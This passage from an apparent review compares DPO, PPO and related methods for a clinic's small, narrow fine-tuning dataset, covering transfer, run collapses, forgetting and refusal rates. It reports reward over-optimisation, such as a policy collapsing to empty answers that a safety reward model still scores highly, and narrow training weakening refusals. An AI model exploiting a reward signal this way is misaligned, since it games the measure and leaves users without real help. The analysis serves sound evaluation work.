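| SFT only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 0.46 | 83.4% | 0.07 |
| SFT, then DPO | 85.2% | 38.3% | 0.24 | 78.5% | 0.07 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 0.41 | 83.0% | 0.07 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% | 0.32 | 82.4% | 0.08 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | 0.21 | 61.4% | 0.22 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 0.35 | 80.2% | 0.25 |

DPO improved the most on Reddit summaries, but almost none of that gain carried over to news. GRPO improved little on Reddit but a lot on news. Without the supervised stage, DPO did better on both, scoring 89.9% on Reddit and 58.1% on news.

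These results measure transfer, or whether training in one field helps in another, rather than forgetting in the usual sense. DPO's 47-point gap between Reddit and news shows that its new skill transferred poorly, but its news summaries still improved, from 16.0% for the base model to 38.3%. The results don't show whether preference training erodes an assistant's habits, because a base model has none to lose. To learn whether a model can still do what it could do before, a clinic would need tests of general abilities like those in Thede and colleagues' audit of models trained on legal and medical data.

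PPO ended with a higher win rate on news than on Reddit posts, even though it was trained on Reddit posts. The two win rates are not directly comparable, because the judge compared Reddit summaries with ones that Reddit users had written and news summaries with a news site's own highlights, which may be easier to beat. Measured against the SFT model, which is a more informative comparison, PPO lost 15 points on Reddit and gained 24 on news. Karouzos and colleagues describe the loss as partial forgetting of the source domain. This is consistent with the Reddit win rate falling back to the base model's level, but it is strange for a policy to forget a task while being trained on it.

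Over-optimisation could produce the same pattern, if the policy converged on a style that the reward model scored too highly and that happened to suit news. PPO also produced the least diverse summaries of any method trained on Reddit data. Another PPO run, which began with supervised training on news alone, had nearly the same results (45.1% and 60.1%), so a single unlucky run probably does not explain the drop. But the drop did not occur when the supervised stage mixed Reddit and news (62.5% and 58.1%), or with OLMo. It seems to depend on the combination of model, starting point and settings.

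The ranking of the methods was also different with OLMo. After supervised training on Reddit data, DPO left the model at 41.1% on Reddit and 40.1% on news, close to the base model's scores, while ORPO reached 67.3% and 54.0%. When the supervised stage used mixed data instead, DPO with the same settings reached 87.8% and 66.9%. Changing the supervised stage made more difference than choosing between DPO and PPO.

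On the forum questions, the shift from engineering to cooking had little effect on win rates. Llama's win rate on cooking was 61.4% before any training. After SFT and preference training on engineering answers, it was between 58.1% and 62.0% for all five preference-training methods. Win rates may not reflect changes in how the models answer, though. Karouzos and colleagues found that models trained on engineering answers often treated cooking as a problem of heat and fat management, and the judge still rated such answers as helpful. The judge agreed with individual human annotators 62% to 80% of the time, roughly as often as the annotators agreed with one another.

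### Target-field data written by a larger model

In the pseudo-labelled runs, the chosen answers were news summaries written by Llama 3.3 70B, and the rejected answers were the original human-written highlights. This data raised the trained Llama model's news win rate to about 80% with every method except PPO. The supervised (SFT) model, which only imitated the 70B model's summaries, did best, so most of the gain came from imitating a stronger model. Using a tenth of the articles, about 29,000, made almost no difference. DPO's news win rate fell from 78.5% to 77.1%, and SFT's rose slightly. That is encouraging for small datasets, but 29,000 examples is still over 20 times what the clinic has.

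The trade-off was a collapse in variety. Summaries of articles about food trends, Greek islands and the rules of football all followed the same template, stating what the article discussed and then what its author argued or advised. The collapse was just as severe with SFT alone, so the preference stage did not cause it. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that online reinforcement learning preserves diversity. Their figures support this for GRPO, but for PPO only with pseudo-labelled data.

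### Why the studies disagree

In Xu and colleagues' main experiments, PPO beats ordinary DPO in every comparison and loses to iterative DPO only on safety, where both give more than 98% safe answers. PPO leads DPO by less than a point on average in Ivison and colleagues' tests, and its rank ranges from best to worst in Karouzos and colleagues'. The results conflict most clearly on safety. Karouzos and colleagues trained models on safety preferences between answers to questions about cybercrime. After a mixed supervised stage, PPO left OLMo with 36.6% safe answers on such questions, against 35.9% for the base model, while KTO reached 70.9%. The data, models and safety measures differ from those used in Xu and colleagues' study, where PPO reached 99.5%, but a difference this large suggests that PPO barely trained in one of the two studies.

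Tuning is a likely reason. Karouzos and colleagues report one setting per method, and two versions of their paper list different KL coefficients for PPO (0.01 and 0.10) beside the same summarisation results. Ivison and colleagues tuned both methods only on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, then used the best settings on their other datasets. Mahadik and Golebiowski (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, tested a dense grid of DPO settings and found that the best learning rate changes with model size and that good settings do not transfer between datasets. DPO's weak results on StackExchange may therefore partly reflect settings chosen for other data. Ivison and colleagues also ran DPO for three epochs at a β of 0.01, whereas similar DPO runs on Reddit summaries peaked within the first epoch.

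One way round the problem of settings is to compare the methods at equal distances from the reference model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived the most reward that any method could gain at a given distance. The best policy π\* satisfies log[π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x). Averaging this over π\*'s answers, then over π₀'s, and subtracting one result from the other gives

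gain in reward = β × [KL(π\* ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π\*)].

They then plotted checkpoints from DPO, PPO and GRPO against this limit on a safety task and a summarisation task. All three methods fell well short of it, while best-of-n sampling came close. The DPO, PPO and GRPO policies therefore moved much further from the reference model than their gains required.

Extra prompts and larger reward models help PPO less than one might expect. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average score only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because mathematics scores improved. With the larger reward model, prompts from GSM8K's own training set raised the GSM8K score from the starting model's 46% to 62%. With the smaller one, prompts from outside UltraFeedback gave worse results than UltraFeedback's own. Extra prompts can also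 do harm. PPO raised a Llama 3 model's reasoning score from 58.6 to 60.8, but with mathematics and coding prompts added, the score after PPO was only 40.6. A clinic with a weak reward model should not expect much benefit from unlabelled messages that differ from its labelled ones.

PPO would still need a source of prompts. Ivison and colleagues found that it took about 900 updates to converge at a batch size of 64. The clinic's 1,300 messages provide about 20 updates per pass, so PPO would need about 44 passes over them. Ivison and colleagues saw occasional collapses after more than one pass over a much larger set.

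These studies also don't report how much their main results vary between repeated training runs. If the run-to-run noise in Melikidze and colleagues' DPO experiments is typical, the difference between two single runs on an average of several benchmarks has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. PPO leads in all five comparisons in Ivison and colleagues' table, but only two of the leads are more than twice that. The overall lead is still significant at the 5% level in a paired t-test, so PPO probably has a small advantage on that model. Karouzos and colleagues found larger differences, but it is unclear whether training again with the same settings would give the same ranking.

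The only evidence here from a dataset that is both narrow and small favors DPO instead, but it is weak. *StatLLaMA* (2026) adapted a Llama model to statistics and tried GRPO, a relative of PPO, on 2,255 statistics examples mixed with school mathematics problems. Changing only the LoRA settings lowered the score on ARC, a test of science questions, from 39.9% to 35.3%. The project switched to DPO and got better results across its benchmarks, but it did not run a matched comparison on the same data.

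## Small-dataset trials and reports from specialist fields

Most comparisons of DPO and PPO used tens of thousands of preference pairs, while a clinic may have 1,300. Evidence on smaller datasets comes from a few controlled trials and from reports on how teams built medical or statistical models. The trials are better evidence about causes because they change one thing at a time. The reports describe work closer to what a clinic would do, but most leave out the comparisons needed to explain their results.

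### Sixty-five sonnets

In the smallest trial, Feng and Yang (2026, *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*) trained GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, to continue a Shakespeare sonnet from its first three lines. The chosen answer in each pair was Shakespeare's own continuation, and the rejected answer was one of the model's attempts. They scored the results with chrF, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many short character sequences a text shares with the original. DPO ran for eight epochs with a β of 0.2.

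| Source of the pairs | Distinct sonnets | Pairs | chrF before DPO | Best chrF | Epoch of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnets already used for SFT | 97 | 97 | 41.75 | 41.94 | 2 |
| Sonnets kept out of SFT | 65 | 65 | 41.46 | 41.74 | 4 |
| The same 65 sonnets, with five rejected answers each | 65 | 325 | 41.46 | 41.46 | 0 |

With 325 pairs, the best checkpoint was the one from before training. Feng and Yang call this a collapse, which may be too strong, since they give no figure for how far the score fell. The gains from the smaller sets are also doubtful. When they sampled from a single checkpoint with 20 random seeds, chrF had a standard deviation of 0.28, as large as the bigger gain. They also picked the best checkpoint using only 12 sonnets, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. But chance should have helped the 325-pair run too. If DPO had changed nothing,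 the probability that at least one of the eight later checkpoints would beat the starting score was about eight in nine. None did, so the extra pairs probably made the model worse.

Feng and Yang blame the repetition of a narrow set of prompts. The 325 pairs contain only 65 chosen answers, so each epoch raises the probability of the same 65 texts five times over. Survey statisticians have a formula for this kind of clustering. If each prompt has m pairs, and ρ is the correlation between pairs that share a prompt, then n pairs carry about as much information as

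n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.8, the 325 pairs are worth about 77. Yet at a batch size of 8, an epoch over them takes 41 updates, against 9 for the 65 pairs. The model therefore received nearly five times as much training per epoch on little more evidence.

Besides the amount of repetition, the rejected answers also differed. The 65-pair set used each sonnet's lowest-scoring eligible attempt, while the 325-pair set also included attempts closer to the original. Overlap between chosen and rejected answers is one cause of likelihood displacement. The DPO loss printed in the paper leaves out the reference model. If the code did the same, the loss did not compare the policy with its starting point, and repeated passes may have done more damage than under ordinary DPO.

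Distinct examples also worked better than repetition in Feng and Yang's supervised experiments, which used much more data. GPT-2 was trained to decide whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing. In about 15 minutes of training, two passes over 283,000 examples gave an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 86.2, while ten passes over 28,300 gave 82.3. A clinic that can collect 1,300 judgements should therefore usually collect them on 1,300 different messages rather than on five pairs for each of 260.

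### Fewer pairs or a shorter run

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) found more encouraging results with small datasets in *Insights into Alignment*. They took a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already had supervised training on chat data, and trained it on different-sized subsets of UltraFeedback, up to the full 63,000 pairs. They tried DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO, which combines an SFT loss with a preference loss and needs no reference model. All four methods got their best MT-Bench scores with between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. Saeidi and colleagues suggest that preference training needs little data because the model has already learned most of what it needs from SFT.

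Their design can't separate the amount of data from the amount of training, because every run lasted one epoch at a batch size of 8, so 1,000 pairs gave 125 updates and 63,000 gave almost 7,900. DPO on Reddit summaries peaked well before the end of its first epoch, on a dataset of ordinary size. Stopping the full run after a few thousand pairs might have worked just as well as using a small subset. UltraFeedback is also broad, so a few thousand pairs from it cover far more kinds of request than a few thousand patient messages do.

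In the same study, Saeidi and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct, a finished assistant like the one a clinic would start from, on UltraFeedback. After DPO it scored 33.6% on GSM8K, compared with 37.7% after supervised training and 38.1% to 38.5% after the other three preference methods. DPO had the highest TruthfulQA score, at 68.2%, compared with 49.5% for the supervised version. Saeidi and colleagues do not list the untouched assistant's scores alongside these, so the results show differences between methods but not how much forgetting each method caused.

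### Single runs that collapse

The clearest evidence of instability comes from *Random Is Hard to Beat*, in which Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether carefully selected pairs train a model better than random ones. They took 10,000 pairs from each of three sources: the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, its helpfulness part, and UltraFeedback. They gave each model one epoch of SFT on the chosen answers, then ran online DPO, in which the policy writes new answers, a judge model picks the better of two, and training continues on those pairs. Each run used LoRA and 625 updates with a batch size of 64, and they repeated every combination with three seeds.

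At the end, they measured the win rate against the SFT model, according to the same judge that had supplied the training labels, and the average change in accuracy on seven standard multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows some of the results with randomly selected pairs, as means and standard deviations over the three seeds.

| Data | Model | Judge | Win rate | Benchmark change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
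| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B | Beaver 7B | 54.9% ± 19.9 | −9.55 ± 15.90 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B | DeBERTa | 78.9% ± 32.3 | −12.35 ± 14.08 |
| Harmlessness | Llama 3.2 3B | DeBERTa | 73.7% ± 38.7 | −11.54 ± 16.03 |
| Harmlessness | Qwen 3 1.7B | DeBERTa | 97.9% ± 1.3 | −5.33 ± 1.50 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B | Skywork 8B | 73.6% ± 2.9 | +0.30 ± 0.56 |
| Helpfulness | Gemma 2B | DeBERTa | 92.9% ± 2.0 | +1.29 ± 0.82 |
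| UltraFeedback | Qwen 3 1.7B | Skywork 8B | 42.6% ± 22.4 | −9.44 ± 15.78 |

A standard deviation of 15.90 is far above the spread of about one point that Melikidze and colleagues measured for ordinary DPO. It probably reflects one collapsed Gemma run rather than a typical loss of about 10 points. If two of the three runs ended at the same value and the third ended d points lower, the standard deviation would be d/√3 and the mean would be d/3 below the two matching runs. For Gemma with the Beaver judge, d would be 27.5, so two runs would have changed by about −0.4 points and one by about −28. The opposite split, with two bad runs and one good one, would require the good run to gain almost 9 points, and no combination in the study gained even 3 on average. Oh and colleagues also attribute the spread to collapses in particular seeds.

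Nine of the study's 54 combinations of data, model, judge and selection method show this pattern, with an average loss of 9 to 12 points and a standard deviation above 14. If each includes one collapsed run, 9 of 162 runs collapsed, or one in 18. A mean and standard deviation describe such results badly, because a developer who trains a single model will nearly always get a normal run and occasionally a collapsed one. The number of collapsed runs and the points each one lost would be more useful.

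When researchers trained Gemma with the Beaver reward model, which scores safety, the policy collapsed and stopped answering. Across the 16 prompts they followed, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 updates and to 4 after 300. From update 500 onwards, all 16 answers were empty, and the win rate was above 70%. An empty answer is harmless, so a safety score is unlikely to penalise it. Llama trained with DeBERTa, a weak reward model, instead wrote fluent sentences on unrelated subjects. For example, it answered a question about what naphthalene does with a remark about an election.

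Oh and colleagues report that policies trained against DeBERTa often reached win rates above 90% while losing more than 10 points on the benchmarks. This describes individual runs, because no average shows both. The closest average is Qwen's, with a 97.9% win rate and a loss of 5.3 points. That result was consistent across seeds, so it looks more like over-optimisation than a sudden collapse. For Llama with DeBERTa, the spread in win rates implies two runs near 96% and one near 29%. If the run at 29% is also the one that lost about 30 benchmark points, the damage did show up in the win rate. The averages don't show whether these were the same run, which matters because it determines whether a developer could have caught the collapse by watching the win rate.

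Collapse occurred even with a broad dataset and a strong judge. Six of the nine cases were on UltraFeedback, which is broad, and five of those six used Skywork, a strong reward model. No combination with a GPT-5 judge showed this pattern, but those runs used a learning rate one fifth as high, which could be why.

Selecting pairs carefully did not reliably prevent collapse either. On the harmlessness data, Gemma's average benchmark score barely changed with selected pairs under both Beaver and DeBERTa, and Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may stabilise fragile models. On UltraFeedback, though, three combinations showed the collapse pattern with selected pairs, as many as with random pairs. Selection also made each cycle of data collection and training take 20 times as long.

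### Steady gains from a fixed set of pairs

DPO's gains can also vary little between random seeds. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model to reconstruct a text from the internal activations a frozen copy of the same model produced while reading it. Over five seeds, DPO raised the model's score on a scale of 0 to 1 by 0.089 for questions about the general meaning (standard deviation 0.010) and by 0.070 for questions about details (standard deviation 0.009). The task is narrow, but the preference dataset was not small, since comparable runs in the study used about 18,000 pairs.

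Several features of the method may explain the difference from online DPO. The SFT model wrote all the candidate answers before the round of training began, so a bad update could not affect the answers that later updates learned from. The researchers kept a pair only if its two answers differed clearly in reward, and they never used a highly repetitive answer as the chosen one. The difference could also be due to chance, because five runs would usually include no collapse if only one in 18 collapsed.

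Further rounds of DPO made the model's writing more repetitive even as its main score improved. In another configuration of the same study, a 4-billion-parameter model reading activations from Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.39 after SFT, 0.47 after one round of DPO and 0.62 after four. The share of answers in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% to 10.8% and then 36.6%. Low variation between seeds after one round is therefore weak evidence about the effects of further rounds.

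### Clinical tasks with 300 to 4,500 examples

Savage and colleagues studied the situation closest to the clinic's. They tried learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ and β values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, chose the settings using a development set, and compared the final models on separate test questions. The table shows scores for the original model, the SFT model and the model after SFT and DPO.

| Task | Training examples | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
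|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a urinary tract infection (F1) | 300 | 0.63 → 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.73 → 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Decide who should reply to a message (F1) | 1,300 | 0.55 → 0.58 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.58 → 0.66 |
| Decide whether a message is urgent (F1) | 1,300 | 0.81 → 0.79 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.87 → 0.85 |
| Answer open-ended medical exam questions (accuracy) | 4,095 | 7% → 28% → 36% | 22% → 33% → 40% |
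| Summarise a discharge note (rating out of 5) | 4,500 | 4.11 → 4.21 → 4.34 | 3.93 → 3.98 → 4.08 |

DPO significantly improved on SFT for both models in three of the five rows, and for Llama alone on urgency. (The abstract gives Mistral's SFT score for "who should reply" as 0.52, not 0.58.) None of the final models collapsed on its own task, but the study did not test general abilities.

Savage and colleagues suggest that DPO helps on harder tasks because rejected answers let the model learn more complex patterns. That may be true of the exam questions, where a wrong option adds information, but it can't explain the results on patient messages. Each decision there had only two possible labels. If the correct label is "physician", the rejected one has to be "medical assistant", so the pair adds nothing to the SFT example. Feng and Yang's Quora task also had two labels, and there DPO without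 SFT reached 89.5% accuracy, almost the same as SFT's 89.9%. The large gain on patient messages may therefore have come from the extra training, or from an SFT stage that stopped too early. A second stage of SFT with the same amount of tuning would have tested this.

GPT-4 wrote the chosen summaries and also rated the results, so part of the gain in summary scores may come from imitating GPT-4's style. The significance tests for all the tasks account for the choice of test questions, but not for variation between training runs.

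### A statistics model

*StatLLaMA* tested abilities outside its main field. The project started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and compared several SFT recipes before applying GRPO or DPO. Its DPO data had 2,382 statistics pairs, written with Google's Gemini, and 2,393 mathematics pairs, and training lasted two epochs. The table shows percentage accuracy on school mathematics, 287 statistics exam questions, and school science. "Balanced" and "statistics-heavy" describe the SFT data.

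| Version | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Statistics | Science (ARC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 64.4 | 37.6 | 43.6 |
| Balanced SFT | 58.5 | 39.7 | 40.4 |
| Balanced SFT, then GRPO (three settings) | 54.0 to 57.2 | 40.1 to 40.4 | 35.3 to 39.9 |
| Balanced SFT, then DPO | 57.9 | 40.1 | 40.3 |
| Statistics-heavy SFT | 54.6 | 41.1 | 40.6 |
| Statistics-heavy SFT, then DPO | 59.0 | 41.5 | 41.8 |

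*StatLLaMA* offers limited evidence for its conclusion that GRPO is unstable and DPO reliable. Its results include only one starting point shared by both methods, the balanced SFT model. From there, DPO kept mathematics and science scores higher than any GRPO run did, although its mathematics score still fell slightly. The paper reports three settings for GRPO but only one for DPO, so its results can't show whether DPO is also sensitive to its settings.

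DPO had its best result after the statistics-heavy SFT, where it recovered 4.4 of the 9.8 points the model had lost in mathematics. Half of the DPO pairs were about mathematics, so part of the recovery came from training on the lost skill again. On statistics, DPO added one correct answer out of 287. The final model still scored more than five points below the original assistant in mathematics, but it answered 11 more statistics questions correctly. The project did not run an automatic test of instruction-following such as IFEval.

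DPO's effect depended heavily on the starting model. When the project began with the base version of Llama, which has no instruction training, DPO lowered the mathematics score from 33.9% to 27.9%. With general instruction training added before SFT, the score still fell, from 36.5% to 27.0%. The project suggests that a model with weak instruction-following can't learn from the difference between chosen and rejected answers. A clinic should be cautious about assuming that DPO's better results on finished assistants will carry over to a base model.

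### A very small medical model

In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) built a medical model with 0.1 billion parameters. They trained a separate version for each of three sets of medical questions, first with SFT and then with DPO on pairs of the correct answer and each incorrect one. The sets were narrow but not small, with between 10,178 and 211,269 training questions each. DPO used a β of 0.1, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and between 500 and 2,000 updates.

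DPO widened the margin between correct and incorrect answers but changed accuracy only slightly. Rahman and colleagues infer that it sharpened distinctions the model could already make and did not add knowledge. On the set with 182,822 questions, the loss on held-out pairs fell from 0.693, where DPO always starts, to 0.661. If every pair had the same margin, the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the incorrect answer's would be about 1.9 times what it was after SFT. A shift of that size changes the model's choice only on questions where the two probabilities were already close. The project has little bearing on forgetting, because it set out to measure medical competence and trained a separate model for each question set, none of them meant to serve as a general assistant.

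### Failures that go unreported

Savage et al. and Rahman et al. compared DPO with the SFT model it started from, but neither team ran PPO or an equally long second stage of SFT on the same data. Their results can therefore show that a recipe worked, but not that another would have done worse. They also can't show how often the recipe fails. If one run in 18 collapsed, as in the online DPO experiments, a team that trained once would have a 94% chance of missing the problem. A team that did see a collapse might well restart the run and publish only the second attempt.

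Papers can also lose whole tasks between versions. A preprint of the clinical study, *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (2024), included a task of choosing between three causes of low blood sodium. The 700 training cases had identical wording and differed only in three laboratory values. Both models began with an F1 score of 0.18, roughly what a model would get by always naming the same cause. They scored 0.18 and 0.16 after SFT, and 0.27 and 0.16 after DPO, which didn't significantly improve either model. The journal version omits this task and shows at least one model improving on every task it includes, so its readers don't learn that several hundred narrow examples left both models little better than guessing.

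## Audits of general abilities and safety after narrow training

The clinical trial tested only clinical skills, and the statistics project added only mathematics and science. Thede and colleagues ran a much wider audit with CapTrack, their suite of tests for forgetting. They took seven models already trained as assistants, trained them further on legal or medical data, and compared each with its original version. The models came from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 4 to 80 billion parameters.

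CapTrack has three groups of tests: CAN for knowledge and skill, WILL for default behaviour and HOW for instruction-following. CAN includes reworded problems and problems in other languages, and HOW includes calling other software and citing the right source. The suite uses about 19,300 test items from 28 existing benchmarks to compute 52 metrics.

CapTrack reports each change as a percentage of the original model's score. A four-point drop is therefore a 5% loss for a model that started at 80 and a 10% loss for one that started at 40, which makes strong models look more stable. CapTrack also counts shorter answers and fewer bullet points or emojis as losses.

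### DPO and supervised training on legal and medical data

Supervised training used 60,000 examples per model, half of them from the model's field. DPO used 126,000 preference pairs per model, 40% from its field and the rest on general chat, reasoning and programming. A clinic with 1,300 pairs and no general data would have a far smaller and narrower dataset, so the audit can't show how much its model would forget.

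With these mixtures, DPO lowered scores by 2.43% on average. The DPO runs used more data than the supervised ones and a learning rate one fifth as high, so Thede and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same number of examples, share of field data, learning rate and batch size. Scores then fell by 2.71% with DPO and by 12.66% with supervised training. An appendix gives the supervised drop as "up to" 12.7%, so the 12.66% may be a worst case rather than an average.

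On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, DPO raised the seven models' scores by an average of 4.3% in the main runs, compared with 2.3% for supervised training, so learning less doesn't explain why DPO forgot less there. The medical results are more mixed. Supervised training improved all seven models at classifying causal claims in biomedical texts, whereas DPO improved four, left one unchanged and lowered two, by 17% and 45%. When a judge compared answers to patients' questions, DPO-trained models beat their originals 69% to 89% of the time, and supervised models did so only 9% to 42% of the time. The DPO pairs came from the same kind of advice forum as this last test. DPO may therefore be more useful to a clinic for writing replies than for sorting messages.

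The DPO runs may also have included some protection against displacement, because the listed settings include an "RPO" coefficient of 0.2. In widely used training software, this coefficient adds an SFT term for the chosen answers. But the loss in the paper is plain DPO, so it is unclear whether the runs used this term.

### What the models lost

Supervised training affected the three model families very differently. The table shows changes after training on the legal mixture, averaged over the models in each family.

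| Ability or behaviour | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | Little change | −4.3% | −11.3% |
| Instruction-following | −2.1% | −13.5% | −2.9% |
| Completeness of answers | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of answers | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |

Larger models were not consistently safer choices. The main exception was citing the right source, where small models lost more.

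One of the largest drops is hard to interpret. Thede and colleagues tested how models handle incomplete requests by cutting the question off the end of a long passage and measuring how often the model still attempted a reply instead of refusing. After supervised training, this rate fell by 17.5% for Llama and 54.9% for Gemma. A refusal may annoy a user who would rather be asked what they meant, but the developer of a legal assistant could want it to refuse rather than guess at a missing question.

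DPO mostly preserved knowledge and reasoning. Its largest loss was in languages other than English, where scores on mathematics and reading questions fell by about 9%, mainly in the Llama and Qwen models. Supervised training again did worse, with a loss of 29.4% for Llama. An English-only test set would miss this loss, but the clinic's patients who write in Spanish or Chinese would notice it.

DPO also made models somewhat less likely to refuse dangerous requests, lowering the refusal score by 1.1% for Qwen and 7.1% for Llama. Some Qwen models became worse at calling other software over several turns, and answers became up to 6.7% shorter. None of these changes is dramatic, but they can't be seen from an average of −2.4%.

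When DPO followed supervised training, it reversed much of the damage. Llama's loss in instruction-following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its answers went from 14.1% less complete than the original model's to 4.8% more complete. This matters because many developers use that order, as the clinical trial did. But most of the DPO pairs were general, so this stage may have retrained the lost behaviors directly, and a clinic whose pairs all concern patient messages may not see the same recovery. Thede and colleagues also warn that higher scores after DPO might reflect padding or rigid answer patterns instead of a restored ability.

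Thede and colleagues tested GRPO on three of the models, using about 41,000 legal samples and a reward model for legal answers. Performance on general abilities fell by about 4% on average, slightly more than with DPO. The GRPO runs apparently used only legal data, so the data, rather than the algorithm, could explain the difference. Llama's declines were mainly in following instructions and producing the required format, which is a serious problem if another program has to read the output. When they replaced the legal mixtures with general ones for supervised training and DPO, forgetting did not consistently fall, so some of it seems to come from further training of any kind.

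### Adding one preference after another

Developers often collect preferences in stages, for example on accuracy one year and on tone the next. If they train on each new set in turn, the later training can undo the earlier. The first work on this problem for language models proposed new algorithms. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2024) designed *CPPO* to avoid the cost of retraining a model completely whenever new feedback arrives. It modifies PPO to balance learning new preferences against keeping old ones. They report that it beat standard continual-learning methods and was also steadier than PPO on a single task.

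The same concern motivated *COPR* (2023). A fuller version, *COPR* (2024), explains that mixing old pairs into later DPO training can backfire because each repetition of the same few pairs pushes the probabilities of the two answers further apart. COPR instead gives each ranked answer a fixed reward. For a pair, the rewards are +½ and −½, so the target ratio between the two probabilities is e^(1/β) times the starting ratio. In later stages, a penalty grows as the policy drifts from the targets for a stored sample of old data. The method outperformed other continual-learning methods on a benchmark built from dialogues, Reddit summaries and film reviews.

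Bhandari and colleagues measured how much a model forgets under plain DPO, with nothing done to prevent it. They used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on one objective and then another, testing four pairings of objectives in both orders. The training sets had 1,878 to 9,000 preference pairs, closer to the size of a specialist dataset than CapTrack's. They were narrow in the criterion being judged, but not in subject. The table shows results for the first objective. An accuracy of 50% means no net change from the original model.

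| Dataset | Order of training | Accuracy on the first objective | Average margin on the first objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 67.0% → 61.4% | 0.925 → 0.707 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 66.1% → 55.4% | 0.731 → 0.228 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% → 80.1% | 4.05 → 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% → 57.0% | 0.925 → 0.720 |
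| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 95.6% → 95.9% | 14.1 → 16.9 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 67.3% → 57.4% | 0.62 → 1.23 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, then honesty | 85.1% → 87.8% | 8.2 → 15.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction-following | 82.4% → 84.1% | 5.3 → 13.1 |

Accuracy fell by 6 to 11 points in five of the eight runs and rose slightly in the other three. In every run, the model kept part of what it learned in the first stage. It kept the harmlessness preference from PKU-SafeRLHF because that preference was strong, with many pairs contrasting a refusal with a plainly unsafe answer. The UltraFeedback objectives hardly differed. After training on instruction-following alone, the model already scored 84.3% on honesty pairs, so the second stage mostly continued the same training.

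The first-stage results on HH-RLHF are more relevant to a developer who plans only one stage of training. Harmlessness training alone lowered accuracy on helpfulness pairs to 38.1%, and helpfulness training alone lowered accuracy on harmlessness pairs to 41.1%. Training on one criterion therefore moved the model in the wrong direction on most pairs for the other criterion. A clinic that trains a model on pairs that reward only caution could similarly make it less helpful.

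Many individual pairs changed substantially in ways the averages don't show. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, 39.3% of helpfulness pairs improved, measured by log-probability per token. The losses were largest among pairs where the model had most strongly favoured the chosen answer. On UltraFeedback, pairs of this kind gained the most. A developer who checks only the pairs that are difficult for the model could therefore miss most of the change in either direction.

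Bhandari and colleagues also checked whether the objectives conflicted directly by measuring the cosine of the angle between the gradients for the new and old objectives during the second stage. A cosine of −1 would mean that every step towards the new objective moved directly away from the old one. The averages ranged from −0.007 to +0.028, so the gradients were almost at right angles, even in runs with clear forgetting. The researchers conclude that forgetting more likely comes from gradual drift or from one objective having a much stronger signal.

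This evidence is weak. The adapters contain 84 million trainable parameters, and two random directions in a space that large would typically have a cosine of about 0.0001, so a value of −0.007 may not be negligible. Updates at right angles to the old gradient can also do damage as the steps add up, because that gradient changes as the weights move.

Their other check, on the weights themselves, is even less informative. They found that the second stage changed the adapter in a direction at right angles to the adapter left by the first. But LoRA software normally fills one of the adapter's two matrices with random values before training. For an adapter of this shape, those values alone have a length of about 48.9, and the measured adapters had lengths of 48.8 to 49.4. The second stage's change was therefore compared almost entirely with random starting values, and nearly any change would be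 at right angles to those.

The study used one seed and scored only existing answers. It didn't test whether the models wrote worse answers or lost general abilities.

### Truthfulness and refusals in very small models

Small organisations may prefer models that run on a single cheap graphics processor. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, adapted three such models (TinyLlama 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B) to healthcare, law and finance. The adaptation was supervised and used LoRA. The data were narrow but not small, at 9,502 to 15,000 examples. The study used preference training only as a possible repair. Combining the models and domains with two versions of the data, four training strategies and three seeds gave 216 runs.

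The original Gemma model scored 53.1% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Its score dropped to 46.2% after healthcare training and 47.5% after finance training, but barely changed after legal training. Llama's score fell about two points after healthcare training and rose about two after legal and finance training. TinyLlama's score changed by two points or less. Adding misleading statements to most of the training examples, and wrong labels to a few, made no consistent difference to the scores.

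To measure safety, Paramkusham sent each model 200 harmful requests and counted replies without a recognisable refusal. TinyLlama refused none of them even before training, so training could not make it refuse less. For Gemma and Llama, the share of replies without a refusal rose in 11 of 12 combinations of model, field and data, by 3.3 points on average, or fewer than seven of the 200 requests. The largest rise was for Gemma after healthcare training, from 1.5% to 11.8%.

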